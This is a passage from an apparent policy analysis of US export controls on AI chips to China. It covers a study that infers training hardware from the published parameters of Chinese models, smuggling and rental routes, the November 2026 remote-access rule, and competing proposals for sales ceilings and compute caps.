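| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | Kimi K3.1-Pro, November 2026 | No separate estimate |
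| MiniMax | MiniMax-M2.7, April 2026 | MiniMax-M3, June 2026 | 500–600 (200–2,000) |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.0-flash, August 2026 | Ling-3.1-flash, October 2026 | 1,100–1,650 (400–6,500) |

Kimi K3.1-Pro has the same seed as K3 and may be K3 with further training, so the six models probably represent five large runs. Moonshot released Kimi K2.7-Code six weeks before K3. That model kept its older Hopper parameters but added a small part that matched the B200 or B300. Moonshot seems to have tried out Blackwell chips before committing a full run to them.

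DePue's chip estimates start from the number of calculations in a training run, which is roughly six times the number of tokens in the training text times the model's active parameters, meaning the parameters used for each token. For each token, every active parameter requires one multiplication and one addition to make a prediction, then about four more calculations to work out the correction.

DeepSeek disclosed that DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which works out to about 3.3 × 10^24 calculations. A cluster of 2,048 H800s running at 35% of their 16-bit speed, the share DePue assumes, would finish in 54 days, close to the 57 days that the company's chip-hours imply. The agreement is partly luck, because DeepSeek did much of the work in eight-bit arithmetic, in which the H800 is twice as fast. Measured against that higher speed, its chips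 ran at closer to 18% of their maximum.

The estimates also assume that a run lasted two to three months (six to eight weeks for DeepSeek-V4-Flash) and that the developer trained the model on the same kind of chip that set its starting values. Other accounts of the study give higher numbers. SecurityLab's *Шесть нейросетей выдали тайну* (2026) reports about 4,500 chips for Kimi K3, and Barik's *Did China use export-banned Nvidia chips* gives about 12,000 for the five runs together, with a range of 7,000 to 22,000. The best estimates in the table total between 6,600 and 9,250. The difference probably comes from revisions to the study. The researchers say they are not confident in these figures, according to The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026).

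Most Chinese developers had not switched. The newest readable models from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun all matched Hopper. The method cannot tell an H800 from an H100, which Washington never allowed into China, or from an H200, so it cannot show whether these developers used legally imported chips or whether any Chinese developer has yet trained a model on the H200s that Washington licensed. Meituan's LongCat 2.0 had no trace of Nvidia hardware, which fits the company's statement that it trained the model on other specialised AI chips.

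### What the study leaves open

The starting values come from the beginning of a training run, so they identify the chip that created the model but not necessarily the chips that trained it. A developer could set the values on one machine and train on another. It would be odd for four companies to do this, since a developer would naturally set the values on the cluster that will do the training, but DePue does not claim proof.

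He found one other kind of chip that could leave the same pattern, AMD's MI300X, if a developer configured it to use exactly 148 or 152 of its cores. AMD and Nvidia chips round one of the calculations slightly differently. In DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 377 surviving values depended on that difference. Of these, 363 matched Nvidia and none matched AMD. The same test could not show whether the other five models used Nvidia or AMD chips. That uncertainty matters little for American policy, because selling the MI300X to China also requires a licence.

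The study does not establish where the chips were, how the developers got access to them or whether anyone broke the law. DePue's method also works only on models with published parameters, so it cannot identify the chips behind the private leading models of ByteDance, one of the largest Chinese buyers of compute.

DePue published his code and samples of the parameters so that others could repeat the work. By 16 November nobody had independently confirmed all his conclusions, according to SecurityLab, and The Vanguard found no comment from the four companies. Some support comes from Michael Kratsios, a White House technology adviser, who said in the summer of 2026 that Moonshot had gained access to high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand, according to China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026). Kratsios cited American intelligence, which outsiders cannot check,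 but he spoke months before DePue reached a compatible result by a different method.

### Smuggled, bought abroad or rented

Smuggling means bringing a chip into China without the required licence. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people associated with Super Micro Computer, a Californian maker of AI servers, in a smuggling case. In November the US government put Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, and its Thai and Malaysian subsidiaries on a trade blacklist, according to Head Topics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations*. Investigators had spent more than two years examining whether Megaspeed diverted chips to China. Megaspeed says it complies with the rules, and Nvidia says it stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025.

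The closest link between smuggling and a particular model comes from The Information, a technology news site. In December 2025 it reported that DeepSeek had built its new model with thousands of chips that intermediaries had taken apart overseas and brought into China. Nvidia called this "far-fetched" and said it had seen no evidence of it. If the report is right, the chips were probably used to build DeepSeek's V4 models. DePue's findings are consistent with the report, but equally consistent with DeepSeek having used rented chips.

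The number of smuggled chips is uncertain. Fernholz, in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models*, cites an Epoch AI estimate that about two million advanced chips entered China in 2024 and 2025 through schemes that hid their destination. The Epoch AI estimate mentioned earlier put smuggled compute at the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025. Both can be right only if the average smuggled chip was about a third as fast as an H100, which seems unlikely because smugglers have a strong incentive to carry the best chips. The lower figure, which Epoch AI published with a range, is therefore safer to use.

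A Chinese company can also try to buy chips through a subsidiary in another country. American rules have required a licence for such sales since October 2023, wherever the subsidiary is, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) addressed them again in guidance of 31 May 2026. Officials refused licences for most of the chips that ByteDance and Alibaba wanted for data centres in South-East Asia.

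Remote access avoided both obstacles. A Malaysian or Singaporean firm could buy the chips, keep them in its own data centre and rent time on them to a customer in Shenzhen. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had earlier advised that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity, since the provider ships nothing to the user. The trade grew quickly, and Epoch AI estimates that Malaysia imported 275,000 Nvidia AI chips in 2024 and 2025, although not all of them served Chinese customers.

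Unemployment Labs cites a Wall Street Journal report that ByteDance would use about 36,000 Blackwell chips in one installation in Malaysia, at a cost of more than $2.5 billion. If the chips are as fast as the B300, they equal about 126,000 H200s by total processing performance (TPP). By November 2026, ByteDance had received about 10,000 H200s under US licences.

An October 2026 Institute for Progress report, cited in Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*, estimated that remote access supplied 24% of China's AI compute. ChinaTalk estimated a fifth. The Institute for Progress had forecast that smuggling would supply 7% of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, far less than renting, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*.

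### The remote-access rule of November 2026

BIS released its rule on remote access on 16 November 2026, and it took effect when it was published on 19 November. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to keep companies from getting around existing restrictions by using data centres in third countries.

The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre provides, or will provide, Chinese customers with compute above 12 million TPP. "Chinese" includes any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China or Macau. The rule also covers companies from other countries under an American arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran. Facilities that share work over a network count as one data centre, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule still applies to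 the chips after delivery, so an operator that later switches to Chinese customers also needs permission.

The limit of 12 million TPP is about 760 H200s or 214 B300s. The smallest of DePue's best estimates, 500 to 600 Blackwell chips for MiniMax-M3, is well above that. A developer that stayed under the limit with 214 B300s would need more than two years for a training run like Kimi K3's. The limit restricts inference and small experiments much less, because a company could rent chips from several unconnected operators and stay below it at each one.

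A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies. There are several exemptions:

- Buyers with headquarters in the United States need no licence for the five countries, provided that the exporter files monthly reports.
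- Data centres may supply compute to Chinese companies for commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products that users see, if the companies use it for nothing else and the operator files a notice.
- Shipments already on their way had 30 days to arrive.

Officials judge applications case by case. Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the limit have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. Public comments close on 18 or 19 January, as law firms disagree on the date. The recommender exemption will be hard to enforce because an operator in Malaysia would have to know which programs its customers run.

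It remains unclear whether the earlier rentals were legal. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*, published two days before the rule, renting Blackwells abroad was not illegal as far as its writer could tell. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), BIS now claims that its October 2023 rule already covered rentals, because chips in a third country that serve a Chinese company are "for" that company. This is hard to reconcile with its earlier advice. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it authority over remote access, which suggests it doubted it already had that authority. The bill passed the House but not the Senate.

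How much the rule matters will depend on enforcement. Washington is sending more export-control officers to its embassies, and the historian Chris Miller told Mint that the rule is significant if there is "at least half-hearted enforcement". Mint also said the rule might start a rush to smuggle chips from Malaysia into China before the February deadline. Chinese developers would then permanently possess chips they had only been renting, and Washington could no longer cut off their access.

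### How far behind the models are

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models, most of them Chinese, trailed the best models overall by four months. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, put the lag at four to seven months on computer security tasks. The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found in a direct comparison in September 2025 that the best American model solved over 20% more software and security tasks than DeepSeek's best. That comparison is now old, and nobody can confidently convert the performance gap into months.

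*Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that Chinese models' lag could grow to as much as nine months because of export controls, immature Chinese hardware and software, and an American crackdown on copying. The Epoch AI and British estimates cover only models released before the remote-access rule, so they measure the lag under controls that still let Chinese developers rent Blackwell chips.

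Distillation is the main reason these lags don't reliably measure compute. In distillation, a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one, which takes far less compute than developing the same abilities independently. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, said in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had together made more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Distillation shortens a lag but does little to help a follower overtake the leader, because it requires a stronger model to copy. If Chinese developers lose access to the outputs of American models while their chips stay the same, the lag should grow, and an observer could wrongly credit the chip controls.

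Better algorithms also make it harder to judge a developer's chip supply from its models. DeepSeek has found ways to get more from each calculation, and if a developer needs half the compute for the same result, even a large shortage may not show in its models. The controls may have contributed to these gains, since engineers with few chips have more reason to use them efficiently. But when developers publish their methods, American companies can apply them to many more chips.

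The lag between release dates can also differ from the lag in use. Suppose an American company works with a new model for three months before releasing it, while a Chinese company releases its own after one month. If the Chinese release comes four months after the American one, the Chinese company began using its model six months after the American company did. Users may see a different gap, because a developer short of chips has to ration a good model. Zhipu did this with its coding product after its December 2025 release.

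### What Chinese developers say about chips

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told a Chinese interviewer in July 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. In its December 2025 report on the V3.2 model, DeepSeek attributed gaps in the model's general knowledge to having less training compute than its leading rivals. Justin Lin, then technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that serving customers used up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote a great deal to research. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years below 20%.

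These people have some reason to exaggerate, since a shortage excuses weak results and helps a company seeking state support. They also have a reason to keep quiet, because each complaint helps the American officials who want to tighten the controls. The shortage is probably real, since their statements agree with the rationing, the prices on the unofficial market and the fact that four developers went to the trouble of obtaining Blackwells.

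### Whether leaked chips make the legal sales harmless

One could conclude that the controls have already failed to hold back the performance of individual Chinese chips. The newest Chinese chips match Blackwells, and the first of them appeared within about a year of the B300's release, while the H200 that Washington licenses calculates no faster than a chip from 2022. On this view, licensed H200s give Chinese developers nothing they cannot already get, so selling them does little harm.

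This is right about the kind of chip but not the quantity. By DePue's best estimates, the five training runs needed 6,600 to 9,250 Blackwells, equal to 23,000 to 32,000 H200s by TPP. Washington's rule would allow China about 850,000 H200s, roughly thirty times as many. The chips needed for those runs are only a small part of what China has, so ChinaTalk's total is a fairer comparison. That total is equivalent to 2.8 million H100s, including smuggled and rented chips. Sales at the legal ceiling would add about 30% to it. Nvidia's latest quarterly revenue could represent about 120,000 H200s, which would add about 4%, so the conclusion holds at the present level of sales but not at the ceiling.

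The opposite argument is that the controls must hurt, because Chinese companies would not otherwise take legal risks and spend heavily to avoid them. The largest of the five clusters would cost up to $200 million at about $70,000 a chip, the price that Unemployment Labs derives from the Malaysian project. That cost does not show that Chinese companies pay a premium, since American companies also pay a great deal for Blackwells and a developer that rents pays only for the time it uses. There is better evidence of high prices inside China, where H200 servers tripled in price within a year.

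The switch to Blackwell is stronger evidence that the limit matters. MiniMax and Ant Group each moved from Hopper to Blackwell within about two months, although their Hoppers could evidently train a model. They must have expected the newer chips to save enough time or money to justify the switch. Five other developers stayed with Hopper, and outsiders cannot tell whether they could not get Blackwells or did not need them.

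Both conclusions can be true, because Chinese developers can get some restricted chips and still have far fewer than they want. In that case each additional legal chip is useful to them, but how useful depends on what they can get elsewhere. While ByteDance could rent 36,000 Blackwells in Malaysia, H200s were of modest interest, and Beijing could turn most of them away without much loss. If the new rule closes the rental route, H200s become the best chips that a Chinese company can lawfully obtain in large numbers. Selling them would then weaken the controls more than it did in the summer of 2026, and a threat to stop selling them would carry more weight.

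The first large models that Chinese developers start training after February 2027 would be a good test of the rule. Matches with Hopper would suggest that it had worked, and matches with Blackwell would suggest that developers had found another route or obtained licences. But the test may not be available for long, because DePue's study has shown Chinese developers that their published parameters can reveal which chip they used. They can hide the chip by generating the starting values differently or by not publishing the parameters.

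## Which sales rules would preserve a lead

A seller that wants to keep trading and stay ahead can limit the speed of each chip, limit the total compute it sells, or keep the chips and rent out time on them. These options differ in how they affect the rival's total compute and its reasons to build its own chips.

### One example for five rules

In this example, the seller starts with 1,000 units of compute and the rival with 100, close to the 10-to-1 advantage that Phillips-Robins and Tan credit to the United States. One unit equals 10,000 of the seller's best chips today. The other assumptions are:

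- The seller's compute triples every year, which CNAS gives as the historical American rate.
- The rival's compute from its own factories and other sources doubles every year. This rate is a guess.
- The seller's best chip has a speed of 100 in the first year and doubles in speed every year. The rival's best starts at 25 and gets 50% faster every year, because Huawei forecasts slower progress than Nvidia's.
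- Where a rule limits only speed, the rival buys three million chips a year, and none of them replaces a chip it would have made. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s by April 2026.

The table shows the seller's compute as a multiple of the rival's. The last column compares the permitted chip with the rival's own best.

| Rule | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Permitted chip's speed relative to the rival's best |
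|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sales | 15 | 22.5 | 34 | None permitted |
| Ceiling fixed at a speed of 35 | 9.8 | 14.8 | 24 | 1.4 times, falling to 0.6 |
| Ceiling 18 months behind the seller's best | 9.8 | 12.5 | 17.5 | 1.4 times, rising to 2.5 |
| Ceiling 20% above the rival's best | 10.3 | 14.4 | 22 | 1.2 times throughout |
| Total compute capped at 10 to 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 4 times, rising to 7 |
| Renting the same compute as under the fixed ceiling | 9.8 | 14.8 | 24, or 34 once renting stops | Same as the fixed ceiling |

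Under the speed limits, the seller's compute grows so fast that its lead keeps widening, though more slowly than it would without sales. The 10-to-1 cap gives up more of the lead than any speed limit because it lets the rival keep buying chips until it has a tenth of the seller's compute.

That ranking depends on the guessed growth rate of the rival's own compute. If that compute also tripled every year, the ratio without sales would stay at 10. Three years of sales would reduce it to 9.0 under the fixed ceiling, 8.6 under the ceiling above the rival's best and 7.8 under the 18-month rule. The cap, which allows the most sales when the rival is falling behind, would allow none.

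### A fixed ceiling, and the computer controls of the 1990s

With a fixed ceiling, the rival's own chips overtake the permitted chip in the second year of the example. Chinese chipmakers would then face no foreign competition at the top of their home market, which would give them a strong commercial reason to improve. The seller's companies would lobby for a higher ceiling as their chips became harder to sell.

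The United States ran a rule of this kind for high-performance computers. From January 1996 it sorted countries into four tiers, with few restrictions on close allies and a near-total ban on countries such as Iran and North Korea. China, Russia and India were in the third tier. Exporters needed a licence to sell a civilian buyer there a computer that could do more than 7,000 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), or a military buyer one that could do more than 2,000.

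The first civilian limit lasted three and a half years. Two administrations then raised it five times in two and a half years, to 12,300 in July 1999, 20,000 and then 28,000 in 2000, 85,000 in January 2001 and 190,000 in January 2002, which was 27 times the first limit. Ordinary computers had improved so quickly that in 1999 Apple advertised a desktop machine as powerful enough to fall under the controls.

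Buyers could also link cheap machines together. The General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency (now the Government Accountability Office), concluded in December 2000 that the export control system was ineffective because it assessed computers individually and ignored clusters of slower ones. In 2002 it said the government needed a more thorough analysis to justify raising the limit to 190,000.

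Buyers can combine weaker AI chips to match stronger ones, as they did with computer processors in the 1990s. About 10,000 H200s can do the work of a few thousand Blackwells. But a fixed performance ceiling could hold for longer this time before ordinary machines catch up. Shops around the world sold the processors used in 1990s clusters, so a ban on the finished computer withheld little. Only a few companies make advanced AI chips, and China cannot yet make enough of its own.

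History also gives reason to doubt two safeguards that lawmakers and officials now favour. A 1997 law made the president wait 180 days after notifying Congress before a higher limit took effect, which delayed the increases but did not stop them. The changes announced in August 2000 removed the separate limit for military buyers, yet the January 2026 rule still relies on distinguishing military users from civilian ones.

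### A ceiling that follows the seller's frontier

A performance ceiling set 18 months behind the seller's best chip is easy to administer, because officials need to know only when each American chip went on sale.

Phillips-Robins and Tan object that under this rule the buyer automatically benefits from American progress. In the example, the permitted chip is 1.4 times as fast as the rival's best in the first year and 2.5 times as fast in the third, so the rule allows more compute than the other two speed limits.

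A rule that allowed the sale of better chips each year would give the rival's companies less reason to buy domestic ones. It would also give the rival's government more reason to fund domestic chips, whatever they cost, because a cutoff would hurt its companies more each year. Beijing's treatment of the H20 and H200 suggests that the second effect would prevail.

### A ceiling that follows the rival's best chip

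This rule rests on foreign availability, meaning that a rival can get an equivalent product without the state that controls exports. If Huawei already sells a chip, refusing to sell a similar one mostly sends customers to Huawei. Phillips-Robins and Tan propose letting American companies match the latest Chinese chip that is widely available. They would count only chips that China can produce in commercial quantities, so that Huawei could not raise the performance limit by demonstrating a fast prototype. By that standard, the H200 was already somewhat too fast.

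In the example, this ceiling preserves more of the lead than the 18-month rule, 22 to 1 compared with 17.5 to 1. But if the rival's chips improved faster than the seller's, tripling in speed every year, the ceiling would allow a chip with a speed of 270 in the third year, two thirds of the seller's best, while the 18-month rule would hold it to 141.

The rule rewards Chinese progress and also depends on China's willingness to import. Rhodium Group thought that keeping China dependent was arguably viable before October 2022 but no longer. Beijing can also keep imports out. Chinese energy-efficiency rules from 2024 technically barred installing the H20, even if officials did not enforce them.

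### A cap on total compute

Phillips-Robins and Tan would combine their speed limit with a quantity limit set to keep US compute at about 8 or 9 times China's. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with China, has proposed a stricter test, under which officials would approve sales only while American data centres had at least 10 times the compute of Chinese ones.

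Under a ratio, every chip the rival makes for itself reduces what it may import by the same amount, so its total compute stays the same until its own output alone reaches the cap. A government that cared only about having compute would therefore have no reason to build factories, but one that feared losing access to imports would build them anyway. It would also gain by hiding their output, since chips that American officials missed would leave room for more imports.

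A fixed ratio can also allow large sales. The 10-to-1 cap in the example allows sales of 1,900 units over three years, and by the end 70% of the rival's compute is imported. A flat cap of 100 units a year would leave the ratio at about 25 to 1. Phillips-Robins and Tan say the administration should tighten its rules over time. The example supports this as long as the rival is growing more slowly than the seller.

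The main practical difficulty is measuring China's compute. Phillips-Robins and Tan put the current ratio between 9 and 12 to 1, so Moolenaar's test might or might not allow sales today. Epoch AI's count of chips by location implies about 7 to 1, which would stop sales. Estimates of Huawei's output also differ widely.

Moolenaar proposes that the intelligence agencies estimate the ratio once a year. Phillips-Robins and Tan reply that the agencies are not set up for this kind of commercial research, and that one mistake in an annual figure would lead to a year of wrongly approved or refused orders. Wrongly approved chips would stay in use for years after the estimate was corrected. They argue that because some error is certain, officials should decide in advance whether they worry more about arming a competitor or losing harmless sales.

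### Renting instead of selling

Renting adds as much to the rival's compute as selling does, for as long as the rental lasts. In the example, if the seller stopped after three years, a rival that had bought 315 units would keep them, and the ratio would still be 24 to 1 on the day of the cut-off. A rival that had rented them would lose 28% of its compute at once, and the ratio would rise to 34 to 1. Renting therefore gives up the same amount of denial as selling but gives the seller much more leverage.

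This also gives the rival's government a stronger reason to want its own chips, because the supply could end suddenly. Its companies may not share that concern. Chinese developers rented Blackwells abroad even while Beijing was keeping H200s out.

Washington's present rules tend to favour selling chips over renting them. The January 2026 rule offers case-by-case review for H200s going into China, where Washington cannot switch them off, but keeps a presumption of denial for sales to Chinese-owned companies elsewhere. The November rule then limited renting. The rented chips were often Blackwells, which are much faster than any chip Washington would allow to be sold to China, so a rule that favoured renting would still need limits on speed and quantity.

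It would also need operators that Washington could rely on. According to Holland & Knight, the November rule is meant to make foreign data centres check their customers. A chip supplier must find out how the data centre screens its customers and whether anyone in China owns or controls them. If the data centre will not provide enough information, officials presume that the supplier knew of the prohibited use. The rule also covers customers from other countries who train advanced models for a Chinese company. These duties fall on companies outside China that want more American chips, so Washington has leverage over them that it lacks over a buyer in Shenzhen.

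### Why the 50% cap does not limit total compute

The January 2026 rule caps each product separately at half of what American customers have received. The Bureau of Industry and Security measures this by the total processing performance (TPP) shipped since the product's launch.

If American customers have bought two million of chip A and one million of the equally fast chip B, China may buy half as many of each, or 1.5 million in total. If officials then make chip C eligible, and Americans have already bought four million of those, China's allowance immediately rises by two million, more than doubling. The volume permitted under the January rule therefore ranges from about 890,000 to 2.3 million H200 equivalents, depending on how many eligible chips Washington licenses.

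The formula also doesn't subtract the chips that China makes, smuggles in or rents abroad, so the allowance would be the same if Huawei's output doubled. If Washington applied the formula to every chip the seller in the example had installed at home, the rival could buy 13,500 units, and the ratio after three years would fall to 1.9 to 1.

The 50% cap is also not a firm limit. Applications that don't meet the rule's conditions revert to the presumption of denial, which officials can set aside. CNAS calls the rule a statement of current policy, since the administration can change it or approve exports above the cap at any time.

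### What officials can check after a sale

Officials can verify most of the conditions that apply before export. They can compare Nvidia's reported American shipments with its records. A US-headquartered testing laboratory with no financial stake in the deal picks a sample from each shipment and confirms the chips' computing speed, memory and interconnect. This would catch a faster chip shipped under a weaker chip's name, but it wouldn't show what the buyer does with the chips.

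The conditions on use are more ambitious. The exporter must describe how the Chinese buyer screens its customers and list any remote users from China, Russia, Iran and several other countries. If the buyer rents out computing time, the exporter must also verify that the buyer will not pass on the parameters of models trained on the chips to anyone not disclosed in the licence, unless the Bureau of Industry and Security agrees. Many Chinese developers publish their models' parameters. A cloud company that did so with a model trained on licensed H200s would seem to break this condition, and no one could recall the files once they were public.

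CNAS considers these promises almost entirely unenforceable. A Chinese buyer can move chips to another company after delivery, and Chinese law requires companies to help the military and security services, so a company may be unable to report honestly on a customer. Ownership is also a poor guide to military ties. CNAS cites a finding by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that nearly three quarters of the organisations winning several AI contracts from the Chinese military were civilian firms with no declared state ownership.

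Ansari (2026) also argues, in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, that export controls in general assume officials can verify who uses a chip after its sale but give them no means of doing so. Screening customers is technically simple for one provider, but a rejected customer can split its work among several others.

Technology could close part of this gap. A location check would show whether a chip had left the data centre named in the licence, but not who was using it over a network. Meters built into the chips could count their calculations, which would help to detect a large training run. Ansari judges that such meters still need research, and cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely. They would come too late for the H200s already sold, and Beijing would have to accept American monitoring inside its data centres.

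### The bills in Congress

American law lets the Commerce Department allow or block chip exports without asking Congress (The Standard, *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*). By mid-November 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson saw a growing consensus for limits (Reuters, *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction*, 2026).

On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach three bills to the annual defence package, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress has passed that package every year for half a century, but had not yet voted on the final version.

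| Bill | What it would do | Status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months | Negotiators have agreed to include it in the defence package |
| Chip Security Act | Make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad | Negotiators have agreed to include it in the defence package |
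| Match Act | Press allies to restrict chipmaking machines for China, then apply American limits to their companies | Negotiators have agreed to include it in the defence package |
| Remote Access Security Act | Give the Commerce Department power over renting | Passed the House; the AI Overwatch Act has provisions with a similar aim |
| GAIN AI Act | Give American buyers priority over Chinese ones | Passed the Senate in 2025, then dropped out of that year's defence package |

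The US Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), as introduced in April, would set a fixed ceiling with an expiry date, refusing any chip with a TPP of 21,000 or more. The H200 falls below that, but a chip first marketed after 1 January 2026 would face a much lower limit of 4,800. Like the January rule, the bill would let Nvidia keep selling an old chip under licence, but not a new one designed to fall just under the 21,000 ceiling. Elizabeth Warren, one of its sponsors, argues that China uses American technology, copies it and then puts American companies out of business (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026).

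The April text also took a step towards capping total compute. Before approving a licence, officials would have to certify to Congress that it would not harm the American advantage in installed computing power. But the bill set no ratio, so an official could certify almost any single sale as too small to matter. In July, Banks announced that the bill was in the Senate's defence package. The summary in his announcement, *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), mentioned certifications about American supply, prohibited users and remote access, but no test of relative compute.

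The April text would also have cancelled existing licences and frozen new ones until the government delivered a strategy for AI competition with China. That strategy would have had to assess whether China would reduce its own chipmaking if it could buy American chips, a claim that much of the case for sales depends on.

Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* reports that a separate House version, which a committee approved 42 to 2 in January, would give Congress 30 days to block certain licences by joint resolution. A president who wanted the sale could veto the resolution, so Congress would usually need two-thirds majorities in both chambers to stop it.

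The GAIN AI Act failed, but Banks says its main principles went into the January rule's safeguards for American buyers. Giving American buyers priority protects the lead when chips are scarce, but it doesn't limit Chinese purchases when factories have spare capacity.

On 30 November, before Congress had acted on chip tracking, Nvidia said it would require certain cloud companies outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence software, which can show the US government where their processors are. An industry group that includes Nvidia had earlier called tracking untested and possibly infeasible. The software should help most against smuggling from third countries, because it could reveal that a chip had been moved to China.

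The Match Act could affect the lead more than any of the sales rules, although it does not regulate chip sales. In the example, the seller's lead after three years without sales is 34 to 1 if the rival's own compute doubles every year and 10 to 1 if it triples. That gap is larger than the difference in lead between any two of the speed limits. Chipmaking machines are among the main influences on how fast the rival's compute grows. Negotiators have softened the bill's maintenance rules. Companies such as the Dutch toolmaker ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines already in China, whereas an earlier version would have banned the work outright.
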